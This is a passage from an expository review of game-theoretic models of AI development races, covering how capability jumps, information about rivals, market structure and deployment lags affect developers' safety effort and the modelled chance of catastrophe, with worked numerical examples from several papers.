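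METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but stressed that it was uncertain. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But large jumps can also come from human research. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes one with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected organisations in April. Anthropic interviewed the staff involved and credited the gains it could identify to human research, without significant help from AI.

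METR's November report on research abilities, by Kinniment and colleagues, measures what publicly available models can do. METR's earlier tests had found that models' time horizons were doubling every four months. The new report adds much longer and more open-ended tasks and finds that some abilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse on tasks where success is a matter of judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its employees found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

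*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment in which models tried to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The AI agents ran experiments costing thousands of dollars in computing time, but their best result achieved only 15% of the human technique's gain. The test covered a single invention, and AI could greatly speed up research without being able to invent such techniques, by writing the code and running the experiments while people choose the ideas.

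In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios of AI development, predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They mean a system so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Before the update, even the most bullish of them gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecast is a judgment based mainly on METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up, including the guess about its cause, so it does not independently confirm either.

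### Whether everyone speeds up or one developer pulls away

The evidence that AI speeds up research is stronger than the evidence that it makes a lead grow. If a rival had started level with Anthropic and kept to the old pace while Anthropic made 1.9 years of progress in a year, Anthropic would now be about eleven months ahead. The public rankings show no such lead. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon was level with Claude Fable 5.1 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Either the rivals also sped up, or Anthropic started from behind and used part of its extra speed to catch up.

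METR's estimate of the acceleration falls from 1.9 times for Anthropic's models to 1.4 times when it includes models from all developers. METR suggests two explanations, but its figures don't settle which is right. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case its real acceleration was smaller than 1.9 times. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case the benchmarks understate its position relative to rivals.

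Unreleased models make the comparison even harder. Mowshowitz points out that including internal Anthropic models raised METR's estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, while public rankings cover only released models. If several developers use unreleased models for research at once, they may all speed up together, as in the second row of the table. But if one developer has a much better internal model and enough compute to use it, its lead could grow without showing in any public ranking.

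## Models in which each developer sets its safety effort once

Models of safety races, unlike the patent-race models, let developers choose how much care to take. In the simplest ones, each developer chooses once and cannot adjust that choice in response to a rival.

### How a lead pays for safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus s wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

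A team that loses to a successful rival gets a payoff of 1 − e, where e is its enmity, or how much it minds losing. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. A company can have high enmity without any hostility, for example if it would go bankrupt by coming second. Its enmity would be low if it could still sell the second-best model.

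Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level below s − D. It compares two payoffs:

- letting the leader win: (1 − e)s
- cutting safety enough to win: just under s − D

The second is larger when s is greater than D/e. The leader can therefore choose safety of up to D/e, or complete safety if D/e is 1 or more, without giving the follower a reason to undercut it.

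With e = 0.5 and a gap of 0.1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. The follower gets 0.1 by losing and could get no more by winning, so it has no incentive to take the lead. If the leader raised its safety to 0.3, the follower would get 0.15 by losing but almost 0.2 by winning, so it would cut its own safety and take the lead. With a gap of 0.4, the leader's safety is 0.8 and the chance of disaster is 20%. These figures are the best case for each gap, because the teams could also settle at lower safety if the follower took even less care.

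In this model, a sudden jump is most dangerous when it leaves the teams nearly tied, and the race is safer when the jump puts one team far ahead. Suppose the leader is 0.4 ahead and chooses a safety level of 0.8. If the follower gains 0.35 in one step, the gap shrinks to 0.05 and the leader's safety falls to 0.1. If the follower instead gains 0.8, it takes the lead by 0.4 and chooses a safety level of 0.8.

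Two of the model's assumptions favour this conclusion. The team with the higher score always wins, and the loser never builds anything, so its carelessness does no harm. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes both assumptions in a model of two states competing for a dangerous military technology. In that model, the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's conduct matters more for safety relative to the winner's. This version fits AI developers better, since a company that comes second still releases its model.

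A large gap may also fail to make a hostile follower more cautious. *Safety Not Guaranteed* analyses when states deploy a risky technology before they have learned how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower is not very capable, the follower holds back from deploying unless it catches up. But according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of the results, a wider gap lowers the risk only when hostility is low, and raises it when hostility is high.

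### What developers know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues compared three cases: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows everyone's. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. When µ is high, capability largely decides the race, and when it is low, a team can gain a lot by cutting safety.

In the first case, all n teams choose the same safety level s, so each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount x raises its chance of winning by x/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth es. If the team would have won anyway, the cut adds x to the risk of disaster, which is an expected loss of x/n. The gain and the loss are equal when s = µ/(en), so safety falls as enmity or the number of teams rises.

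Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | 2 teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 2 teams, µ = 2, e = 0.5 | 2 teams, µ = 0.5, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, µ = 2, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 50% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 19% | 78% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 23% | 67% | 67% |

Risk is always lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own, which Armstrong and colleagues present as a case where people would be better off not knowing something. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, so the winner is dangerous only if every team is weak. When capabilities are public, the leader takes risks whenever the second team is close behind, however strong both are. Public knowledge is therefore more dangerous than each team knowing only its own capability when skill matters a lot, but it can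 be safer when skill matters little and enmity is low, as in the third column.

In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers knew almost nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities, because nobody knew how hard the problem was or which approach would work. Developers today are between knowing only their own capabilities and knowing everyone's, since they can see their rivals' released models but not their internal ones.

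The effect of public information also depends on how much luck is involved in the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues gave the weaker side some chance of winning and used "decisiveness" to mean how much a lead matters. In their formula, a state whose capability minus safety effort is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins 62% of the time if decisiveness is 5, and over 99% of the time if it is 50. More decisive races are usually more dangerous. Unless decisiveness is high, public information reduces the risk on average, because the benefit of discovering a wide gap, after which the rivals compete less, outweighs the harm of discovering a near tie.

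The same ranking could therefore do good or harm, depending on how decisive the race is. Letting developers see where they stand helps if a small lead in AI brings only a few extra customers until the next release. News of a near tie would be much more dangerous if the first developer to automate its research would gain a permanent advantage.

### Development speed and the hazard externality

Developers can also take care by slowing down, which gives safety research time to catch up. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimated how much slower developers would go if the same rule applied to all of them. The model covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three identical developers each choose what share of their computing power to use to make models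 more capable. Safety research always gets 5%, and the rest serves customers.

The model represents danger as a hazard, the probability per month of a catastrophe given that none has happened yet. The hazard rises with capability and falls as safety knowledge accumulates. A year of safety research at the usual rate cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. Delay allows time for more of this research, but it also exposes the world to each level of capability for longer. In Gan's main scenario, the benefit of the added research outweighs the harm from longer exposure.

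Two forces make competing developers go faster than they would under a common rule. One is a commercial prize, which a developer is more likely to win if it finishes early. The other is what Gan calls the hazard externality. A catastrophe would destroy every developer's business, but each considers only its own loss when it decides how fast to go. With three developers, each counts a third of the hazard that its speed adds.

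When all three developers race, one more month of delay by everyone would lower the total hazard enough to raise each developer's expected payoff by about 8.3%. A developer that waits alone gets a third of that benefit, or about 2.75%. It loses 0.25% because its income arrives later and another 2.5% because a rival is more likely to win the prize. These losses cancel the gain, so it has no reason to slow down. Under a common rule, delay doesn't change anyone's odds of winning, so each developer loses only 0.25% per month, and they all keep slowing down until the safety benefit of another month falls to 0.25%.

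| | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Race without the hazard externality | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Race without the contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The model assumes that total computing power doubles every six months. After 69 months, a 0.06% share is therefore over three times as much computing power as a racing developer used at the start, so a developer using that share has not completely stopped.

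The contribution of each force depends on which one Gan removes first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the reduction achieved under the common rule. If Gan removes the hazard externality first, the contest accounts for only 39% of that reduction. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65% and the hazard externality for 35%. The order matters because the forces multiply each other, so a developer that ignores two thirds of the hazard will take far greater risks for the same prize.

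Gan took the 18 months of racing and the 75% chance of catastrophe from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and did not derive the 18 months from the developers' incentives. Gan assumed that racing developers put half of their computing power into capability research, then chose the strength of the contest that would make this share the best choice for each of them. At that strength, a one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5. The 69 months are a result of the model, but they depend on these inputs.

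This method attributes to the contest any speed that the other forces cannot explain, even if developers actually race because they doubt the danger. In Gan's checks, if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the contest explains 44% of the difference on average and the hazard externality explains the larger part. If the chance is below about 12%, developers would put more than half of their computing power into research even with no prize for being early, so a company whose leaders put the risk at 5% would race in this model whether or not a lead won it any customers.

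The strength of the contest has a large effect on the outcome. If it were half as strong, developers would spend 8% of their computing power on capability research, takeoff would last 29 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be 49%. If it were twice as strong, they would spend the maximum of 95%, takeoff would last under 15 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be 81%. One of the most important unknowns is therefore how many customers a head start wins. The model cannot represent a sudden lead, because its developers are identical and all finish together.

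More safety work reduces risk less than it could, because developers respond by speeding up. When Gan raised every developer's safety share from 5% to 25%, the developers increased their research share to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe fell only to 54%. The chance would be 4% with the same safety share under a common rule. Gan therefore expects that the White House accord of September 2026, which audits safety but does not limit speed, will not slow the race.

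One developer's restraint also has a limited effect. If one developer alone adopts the common rule's 0.06%, the other two cut their research share only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a reduction about a quarter as large as the rule would achieve if it bound all three.

Like a common rule, immediate publication of all capability findings by every developer would remove both forces in the model. No developer could get ahead, and each one's research would advance the same shared frontier. Each would therefore choose the slower pace out of self-interest. Gan notes that real open releases come late, leave some research secret, and can be read by foreign rivals.

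### The effect of more developers

Adding competitors usually makes these races more dangerous, because a larger field makes it more likely that some team is close behind the leader. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 42% to 67% when capabilities are public, µ is 2 and enmity is at its maximum.

However, having more teams makes disaster less likely when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting. At µ = 10, the chance of disaster is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a larger field is more likely to include a strong team, so the winner tends to be safer.

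Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reached a similar conclusion with a model of firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of being first, while safety lowers the risk of "doom" but delays AGI. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

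Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. UChicago Harris (2026) quotes Dziuda as explaining that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win. In an invented example, AGI has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe in which every firm loses 200, and otherwise earns the winner 100. The winner's expected payoff is −20 (0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200), and a loser's is −80. Every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but would rather win the race than lose it if somebody is going to build it anyway.

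More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk of doom reverses at the critical size. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources can make development safer when there are few firms, because each can then do more safety work as well as move faster. A limit on computing power could therefore make development less safe in a market with only two or three developers. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful than Gan about restraint by one firm. In their model, rivals should slow down if a company can convincingly commit to a slower and safer approach.

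In Gan's model, each additional developer brings its own computing power. Two developers use 11% of their computing power for capability research and take 28 months, with a 53% chance of catastrophe. Three use 50%, and four or five use the maximum of 95%. With each newcomer, a developer has another rival to take the prize from and counts a smaller share of the hazard.

These figures assume that the total hazard at a given research share stays the same however many developers there are. If each developer instead adds its own hazard, the share of the hazard that each one counts no longer shrinks, and developers may do less research as the field grows. In every case Gan calculated, the overall risk still rises as the number of developers grows from one to five, because there are more places where something can go wrong.

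### Releasing too early and waiting for a rival

In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) modeled two firms that can each release a product now or test it first and release it later. Releasing a product reveals whether it is safe, and the firm can withdraw it if it is not. Testing catches an unsafe product only some of the time. The firms' products may be similar, so that a flaw in one suggests a flaw in the other. If only one firm releases early and its product is safe, that firm keeps more than half of the market when the other enters.

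Choi and colleagues call it a race to the bottom when both firms release early although they would earn more together by waiting. For example, suppose that a safe product earns 1 per period for the whole market and an unsafe one costs 1 in damages. There is a 55% chance that both products are unsafe and a 45% chance that both are safe. Tests catch every flaw, and a firm that enters first keeps 80% of the market. One firm's expected profits over the two periods are:

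| | Rival releases now | Rival tests first |
|---|---|---|
| Firm releases now | 0.175 | 0.26 |
| Firm tests first | 0.09 | 0.225 |

Each firm earns more by releasing now, whatever its rival does. Both therefore release untested products and earn 0.175 each, although they would have earned 0.225 if both had tested.

If the chance of a flaw is 60%, each firm prefers to do what it expects its rival to do, whether that is testing first or releasing immediately. Choi and colleagues call the outcome in which both release immediately a race to the bottom driven by fear of missing out. A false rumour that a competitor is about to release could start such a race. If the chance of a flaw is 65%, both firms test first whatever they expect their rival to do.

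The opposite problem arises when tests are less reliable and the products are similar. Each firm then wants its rival to go first and reveal whether the technology is safe. Suppose the chance of a flaw is 60%, tests catch only three quarters of unsafe products, and the first firm to enter keeps 60% of the market. A firm that releases alone expects to earn 0.04, compared with about 0.07 if both wait. If its rival releases, it expects to earn 0.16 by waiting and 0.1 by releasing too. Both firms therefore wait and earn about 0.14 in total, although they would have earned 0.2 if at least one had released.

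Across the cases that Choi and colleagues studied in detail, firms tend to release too early when the risk is moderate and wait too long when it is higher. At even higher risk, they wait whether or not they compete. A stronger first-mover advantage makes early release more likely. So does similarity between the products, because two safe products will share the market later, which makes a head start more valuable. But similarity also makes a rival's experience more informative, which can lead firms to wait instead.

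The firms wait "too long" in the sense that the delay lowers their combined profits. The public may be better off with the delay, because the damages firms pay may cover only part of the harm. Watching a rival also helps only if a dangerous product can be withdrawn before it does lasting harm. If the first release caused an irreversible catastrophe, the second firm would learn about the danger too late.

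### When competition increases safety spending

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that provides an AI model and several customer firms that build it into their products, such as travel agencies with a booking chatbot. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice, its agency loses money and reputation. Both the provider and the agencies can pay for extra safety training. Tsoy found that competition generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit.

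The sign reverses because each agency pays only for its own accidents. Safer chatbots lower an agency's costs, so it can take sales from its rivals. Some of its gain is their loss, so the agencies would spend less on safety if they acted together. In the race models, a disaster hurts every developer equally, so taking more care slows a developer down without giving it any advantage over the others. If accidents in Tsoy's model hurt all the agencies equally, an agency could no longer use safety to get ahead of its rivals.

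Even here, each agency may do less safety training when it has more competitors. Suppose the agencies' services are partly interchangeable (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), doubling safety training halves the cost of accidents, and the agencies pay that cost in full. With two agencies, each does about 15% more safety training than would be best for the industry. With five, each does about 53% more than would be best, but 17% less than each did when there were two, because each agency sells less and so gains less from lower costs.

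Frontier developers are more like Tsoy's provider than like the travel agencies. The provider does not pay for accidents directly, and it benefits from safety only because customers will pay more for a safer model. It may spend too little on safety because the fees it negotiates capture only part of what that safety is worth to customers. Tsoy considers only smaller failures that more training data can reduce, such as toxic language or bad advice, and excludes catastrophic risks. Competition could therefore make AI products more reliable in everyday use while developers still neglect dangers that no single customer would pay to prevent.

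## Models in which developers respond to the gap between them

AI developers make new decisions with each system they build, and can speed up or hold back once they see where they stand. Models that include these reactions come closest to describing how a sudden lead affects caution, because a developer that sets its safety effort only once cannot react when a rival pulls ahead. These models reach different results, mainly because they make different assumptions about whose technology is dangerous and whether a developer that is behind can still win.

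### Racing and pacing

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* describes two AI firms that each choose a speed of development at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold marks the capability that safety research and institutions can currently handle. It rises at a fixed speed g, which is slower than racing. There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once either firm exceeds it, both face a hazard that depends on how far the leader is above it, and a disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. Pacing means moving along the threshold at speed g.

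A firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns a profit of e^(aA − bB), where a is greater than b. If a = 2 and b = 1, a firm that gains 0.1 in capability raises its own profit by about 22% and cuts its rival's by about 10%. If both gain 0.1, both earn about 11% more, so they have a reason to develop even without rivalry.

Racing and pacing are easiest to compare when the hazard is the same everywhere above the threshold. If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(a − b), but they also face the hazard. If the hazard is smaller than this extra growth, both prefer to race, whatever their rival promises.

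If its rival always races, a leader that slows to the speed of the threshold gives up growth of (1 − g)a but escapes the hazard. The rival advances at the same speed either way, so the leader slows down only if the hazard is greater than (1 − g)a.

When the hazard rises with distance from the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh summarise it as an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold equally costly. Three outcomes are possible:

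| Effective hazard | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(a − b) | Racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing or pacing, depending on what each firm expects of the other |
| Above (1 − g)a | Pacing only |

If the threshold rises at half the racing speed (g = 1/2), the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At g = 0.8 they fall to 0.2 and 0.4, because racing then adds less growth. Faster safety progress therefore makes restraint easier to sustain, as do greater danger and more patient firms.

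In the paper's main example, g is 1/2 and the effective hazard is 0.9, so firms may either race or pace. The leader is exactly on the threshold, 0.1 ahead of its follower, and the firms discount future profits at a rate of 3 per period. If the leader slows to the speed of the threshold, the follower draws level after 0.2 periods. The leader's payoff, per unit of its initial profit, is:

- 0.3448 if it races immediately
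- 0.3396 if it slows down but the follower keeps racing after drawing level
- 0.3699 if it slows down and both firms then pace

While the leader waits, its own growth and the follower's progress cancel out, so its profit stays constant and the wait is worth 0.1504. Discounting multiplies the value of what follows by 0.5488. Before discounting, racing after the wait is worth 0.3448 and pacing is worth 0.4. The total is therefore 0.1504 + 0.5488 × 0.3448 = 0.3396 if racing follows the wait, and 0.1504 + 0.5488 × 0.4 = 0.3699 if pacing does. The leader's best choice therefore depends on what it expects the follower to do after catching up.

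### When a leader waits for its follower

In the pacing equilibrium, the follower races until it catches up with the leader. Its racing shortens the leader's wait and adds no danger, because only the leader's capability affects the hazard. If the follower slowed down too, waiting would be less worthwhile for the leader, which might then race.

The leader waits only if its lead is small and it is not far above the threshold. If the hazard is 0.9 everywhere above the threshold, a leader on the threshold will wait for a follower that is up to 0.29 behind. A lead of that size makes the leader's profit about 34% higher than it would be if the follower caught up. A leader that is further ahead would lose too much by waiting, so it races.

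Firms are less willing to give up a lead they gained suddenly. The model limits how fast firms can advance, so it contains no jumps, but it specifies what firms do from any starting position, including the one just after a jump. Suppose two firms are level on the threshold and one jumps ahead. That firm is now above the threshold, so even if it pauses, its existing technology remains dangerous until safety catches up. With the same numbers, it waits only if the jump is smaller than about 0.043, roughly a seventh of the lead it would give up if it were on the threshold. After a larger jump, both firms race.

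A jump by the follower can have the opposite effect. If it brings the follower level with a leader on the threshold, both firms can start pacing immediately.

The model assumes that firms know exactly where the threshold is, and that it rises at the same speed whatever they spend on safety. Both assumptions make restraint look easier than it probably is. The model also assumes that firms care only about their own lost profits, which makes restraint look harder. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would restrain themselves more readily if they also counted the harm to everyone else.

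### Hidden models and slow news

Firms can also sustain pacing with the threat that if either one races, both will race from then on. The threat is weaker if a firm can race in secret. In a version of the model with a deployment lag, a new system earns profits, creates danger and becomes visible to the rival only after a fixed delay. A firm that starts racing builds a lead during that delay and keeps it throughout the race that follows.

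With a hazard of 0.9 and the other numbers as before, firms can sustain pacing if the lag is at most about 0.61 periods. In that time, a cheating firm could build a hidden lead of 0.30 and earn about 84% more profit than by pacing. With a hazard of 0.6, the limit falls to 0.09 periods. Secrecy is therefore most damaging when the danger is just large enough to make pacing worthwhile. If the effective hazard is above the upper cutoff, firms can sustain pacing whatever the lag. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting an evaluator such as METR report on their internal models.

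*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which presents a companion model, assumes that a firm that stops developing can never start again, and that danger comes only from pushing the frontier forward. Once both firms stop, the danger ends and they keep earning from what they have built. When each firm sees immediately that the other has stopped, the competing firms develop the technology at least as far as a monopolist would, but not past a definite limit.

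How far the firms go depends heavily on how much of the market a lead wins. In one of the paper's examples, a firm's revenue grows with its own technology, and the hazard starts at 0.2 and rises by about 50% with each unit of progress. If the firms always split the market equally, both stop after 1.0 units, and the chance of disaster is 22%. If a firm that is one unit ahead gets 73% of the market, they stop between 1.9 and 3.5 units, and the chance of disaster is between 44% and 78%. In the equilibrium Fudenberg and Koh calculate for this case, both stop at 3.5 units.

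This gets worse when each firm is slow to learn that the other has stopped. A firm that stops first loses ground while its rival continues, and the danger lasts until the rival notices and stops too. If the delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. Each firm may also suspect that its rival would never stop. When trust is low, both race to disaster in every equilibrium.

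Faster news does not always help in this model. At intermediate levels of trust, it can lead each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped, which eliminates an equilibrium in which both stop at once. That equilibrium returns only when news is faster still. Firms wait because stopping is permanent, which makes going first risky. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a firm that has slowed down can speed up again, and a shorter lag makes pacing easier to sustain.

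### A follower that can win from behind

In both of these models, the follower's technology is harmless as long as the follower is behind. *Safety Not Guaranteed* instead assumes that a follower can deploy a dangerous technology and win with it. The paper is a 2022 draft marked preliminary, and Fudenberg and Koh still listed it as a working paper in September 2026.

In the model, two states each have one of three levels of knowledge. In each period, a state may learn enough to reach the next level, and it deploys either the most powerful AI it can build, a weaker one that it understands better, or nothing. A more powerful AI is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. A state that reaches the third level can win safely. A disaster reduces each state's payoff by 1, and losing reduces a state's payoff by e, the enmity between the two states.

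For example, suppose that an attempt with the basic version does nothing 86% of the time. For a state at the second level, the basic version has a 1% chance of causing a disaster and a 13% chance of winning. A follower at the first level understands it less well, so its chances are 11% and 3%. Each state has a 1% chance per period of learning enough to move up a level. The total chance that the race ends in disaster is then:

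| Enmity | Follower one level behind | Both at the second level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7% | 7% |
| 0.9 | 41% | 7% |

When enmity is 0.3, the follower waits, because losing is not bad enough to justify an 11% risk of disaster. When enmity is 0.9, losing is almost as bad as a disaster, so the follower gambles even though its attempt is far more likely to cause a disaster than to win. If it catches up, it becomes more cautious, because it can get the same chance of winning more safely. A jump that puts one of two bitter rivals ahead could therefore make the race much more dangerous. An AI company might become as desperate as a hostile state if it thought its rival's lead was about to become permanent.

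The follower cuts corners on safety only if doing so gives it some chance of winning, so the most dangerous follower is close enough to win by cutting corners but too far behind to win otherwise. The leader may then also take greater risks to win before the follower causes a disaster.

The trade-off between safety and performance can also cause safety research to raise the chance of disaster. Suppose enmity is 0.3 and both states are at the second level. The weaker version does nothing half the time and has a 5% risk of disaster, while the stronger version nearly always either wins or causes a disaster. If the stronger version has a 22% risk, both states deploy the weaker one, and the total chance of disaster is 9%. If research lowers the stronger version's risk to 20%, both switch to it, and the total rises to 21%. Further improvements then reduce the total, but it stays above 9% until the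 stronger version's risk falls below about 8%.

### Trading technology for restraint

A leader might avoid a race by giving its follower something to lose. In *The IAEA Solution*, also a preliminary draft, Stafford and Trager (2022) analyse such a bargain between two states. They compare it to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries gave up nuclear weapons and got help with civilian nuclear power, partly through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

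In the model, both states earn income from ordinary AI discoveries. Any new discovery may turn out to be "transformative AI", which benefits the state that finds it first and harms the other. Research can also cause accidents that hurt both. Under the bargain, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it gives the follower an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either state breaks the bargain, both race.

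In one worked example, the bargain holds only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. With a gap of one, the follower has a good enough chance of winning that it prefers to race, and with a gap of three or more, the leader has so little to fear that it prefers to keep its discoveries. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. The effect depends on high stakes, because a leader that would lose little by coming second has no reason to share. When they reduced the penalty for losing from 4 to 1 per period, the leader refused to share at any gap.

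The bargain can survive any amount of steady progress. A leader that makes ten discoveries one at a time and shares an old one after each is still two ahead. The model allows only one discovery per period, but its logic suggests that the bargain would fail if the leader made two at once. The leader would then be four ahead and would have to share two older discoveries to restore the gap. A discovery earns the leader 0.9 per period while it is exclusive and half of that once shared, so sharing two would reduce its earnings by 0.9 in every later period. In the model, a leader that is three ahead and makes one more discovery already refuses to give up 0.45, so a leader that had to give up 0.9 would refuse too, and the follower would go back to research. An unexpected discovery by the follower would also break the bargain, by reducing the gap to one.

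A jump can have the opposite effect when ordinary discoveries earn little. A follower that falls far enough behind gives up because research is no longer worthwhile, and the race ends without any bargain.

A leader can more reliably persuade a follower to stay out of the race by sharing technology than by offering money. If the leader pays the follower to stay out, the gap grows until the leader no longer needs to pay. The follower can foresee this, so it may refuse the deal. Sharing technology keeps the follower close enough to race again, so the leader still has a reason to honour the agreement.

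Some bargains can also work when the follower cannot see the leader's discoveries, with the leader sharing one at regular intervals. But after a run of bad luck, the leader may have nothing left to share, and the follower cannot tell this from cheating.

### Short races and long races

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, leave the gap out of their model and study how the length of a race affects caution. Developers compete in pairs over many rounds for a large final prize and earn income from products in each round. A developer that ignores safety saves money and moves faster, but it may suffer a setback that wipes out its gains, and others may discover this and reject its product for that round. Developers tend to copy whichever approach has been earning more rather than calculate their best strategy.

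Suppose that unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, the prize is 10,000, and products bring in 4 per round for the two developers together. Safety costs 1 per round. A developer that is always unsafe has a 60% chance of a setback and a 10% chance of being caught in any round. A developer's average earnings per round are then:

| | Safe, rival safe | Unsafe, rival safe | Safe, rival unsafe | Unsafe, rival unsafe |
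|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 rounds | 51 | 61 | 0.8 | 31 |
| 1,000,000 rounds | 1.0 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

In the short race, the prize is worth 100 per round, so speed matters most. Each developer earns more by being unsafe, whatever its rival does, although both would earn more if both were safe than if both were unsafe. In the long race, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round, and each developer earns more by being safe.

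Han and colleagues found that developers in short races face this dilemma when the chance of a setback is between 33% and 78%. Above 78%, safe development spreads without regulation. Below 33%, developers are better off on average if they are all unsafe, but that average leaves out any harm to the public. In long races, the chance of being caught matters much more than speed, which hardly affects the outcome.

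Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, found that in a short race, a developer that starts safely and then copies its rival's last move does not make the outcome safer, because an unsafe rival can still win the prize. Safe developers can prevail throughout the dilemma range if they can stop unsafe rivals completely, even when doing so slows the safe developers by the same amount.

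A capability jump matters in these models only if it changes how long the race will last. With the values in the table, being unsafe is the better strategy against any rival if the race lasts fewer than about 7,400 rounds, and being safe is better if it lasts more than about 62,500. A breakthrough that made the final prize look close could therefore lead cautious developers to abandon safety, even if the gap between them stayed the same.

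### Why the predictions differ

The models make different predictions about what happens when a leader jumps further ahead:

| Model | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Fudenberg and Koh, pacing equilibrium, small lead | Waits until the follower draws level | Races until level, then paces |
| Fudenberg and Koh, large lead | Races | Races |
| *Safety Not Guaranteed*, low enmity | Deploys a cautious version or waits | Waits |
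| *Safety Not Guaranteed*, high enmity | Deploys a cautious version, or sometimes its riskiest | Deploys its riskiest version if that could win |
| Stafford and Trager, bargain in place | Stops sharing | Resumes research |
| Han and colleagues | Reacts only if the race gets shorter | Reacts only if the race gets shorter |

In Armstrong and colleagues' one-shot race, by contrast, a wide lead makes the leader more careful. A lead there is useful only for winning, so the leader can give up whatever part of it isn't needed to improve safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a lead earns extra profit for as long as it lasts, so giving up any part of it reduces the leader's profit. AI developers are closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model if customers switch quickly to a better AI system, and closer to Armstrong and colleagues' if most customers stay with their current developer.

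If the main risk is losing control of the most capable system in existence, a careless follower adds little danger until it takes the lead. But a follower that skips its tests could cause a disaster while still behind if the main risk is someone using a widely available model to build a weapon. In that case, a jump by the leader is dangerous partly because of how the follower responds, and *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that people may respond badly.

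The models also differ on the effects of openness. When developers choose their safety effort only once, as in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, learning a rival's position can lead them to put more effort into safety if the gap is wide and less if it is narrow. When they choose repeatedly, the same information also lets each developer see whether the other has stopped holding back, and the prospect of being noticed helps keep both restrained.

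## Experiments on how people in a race trade safety for speed

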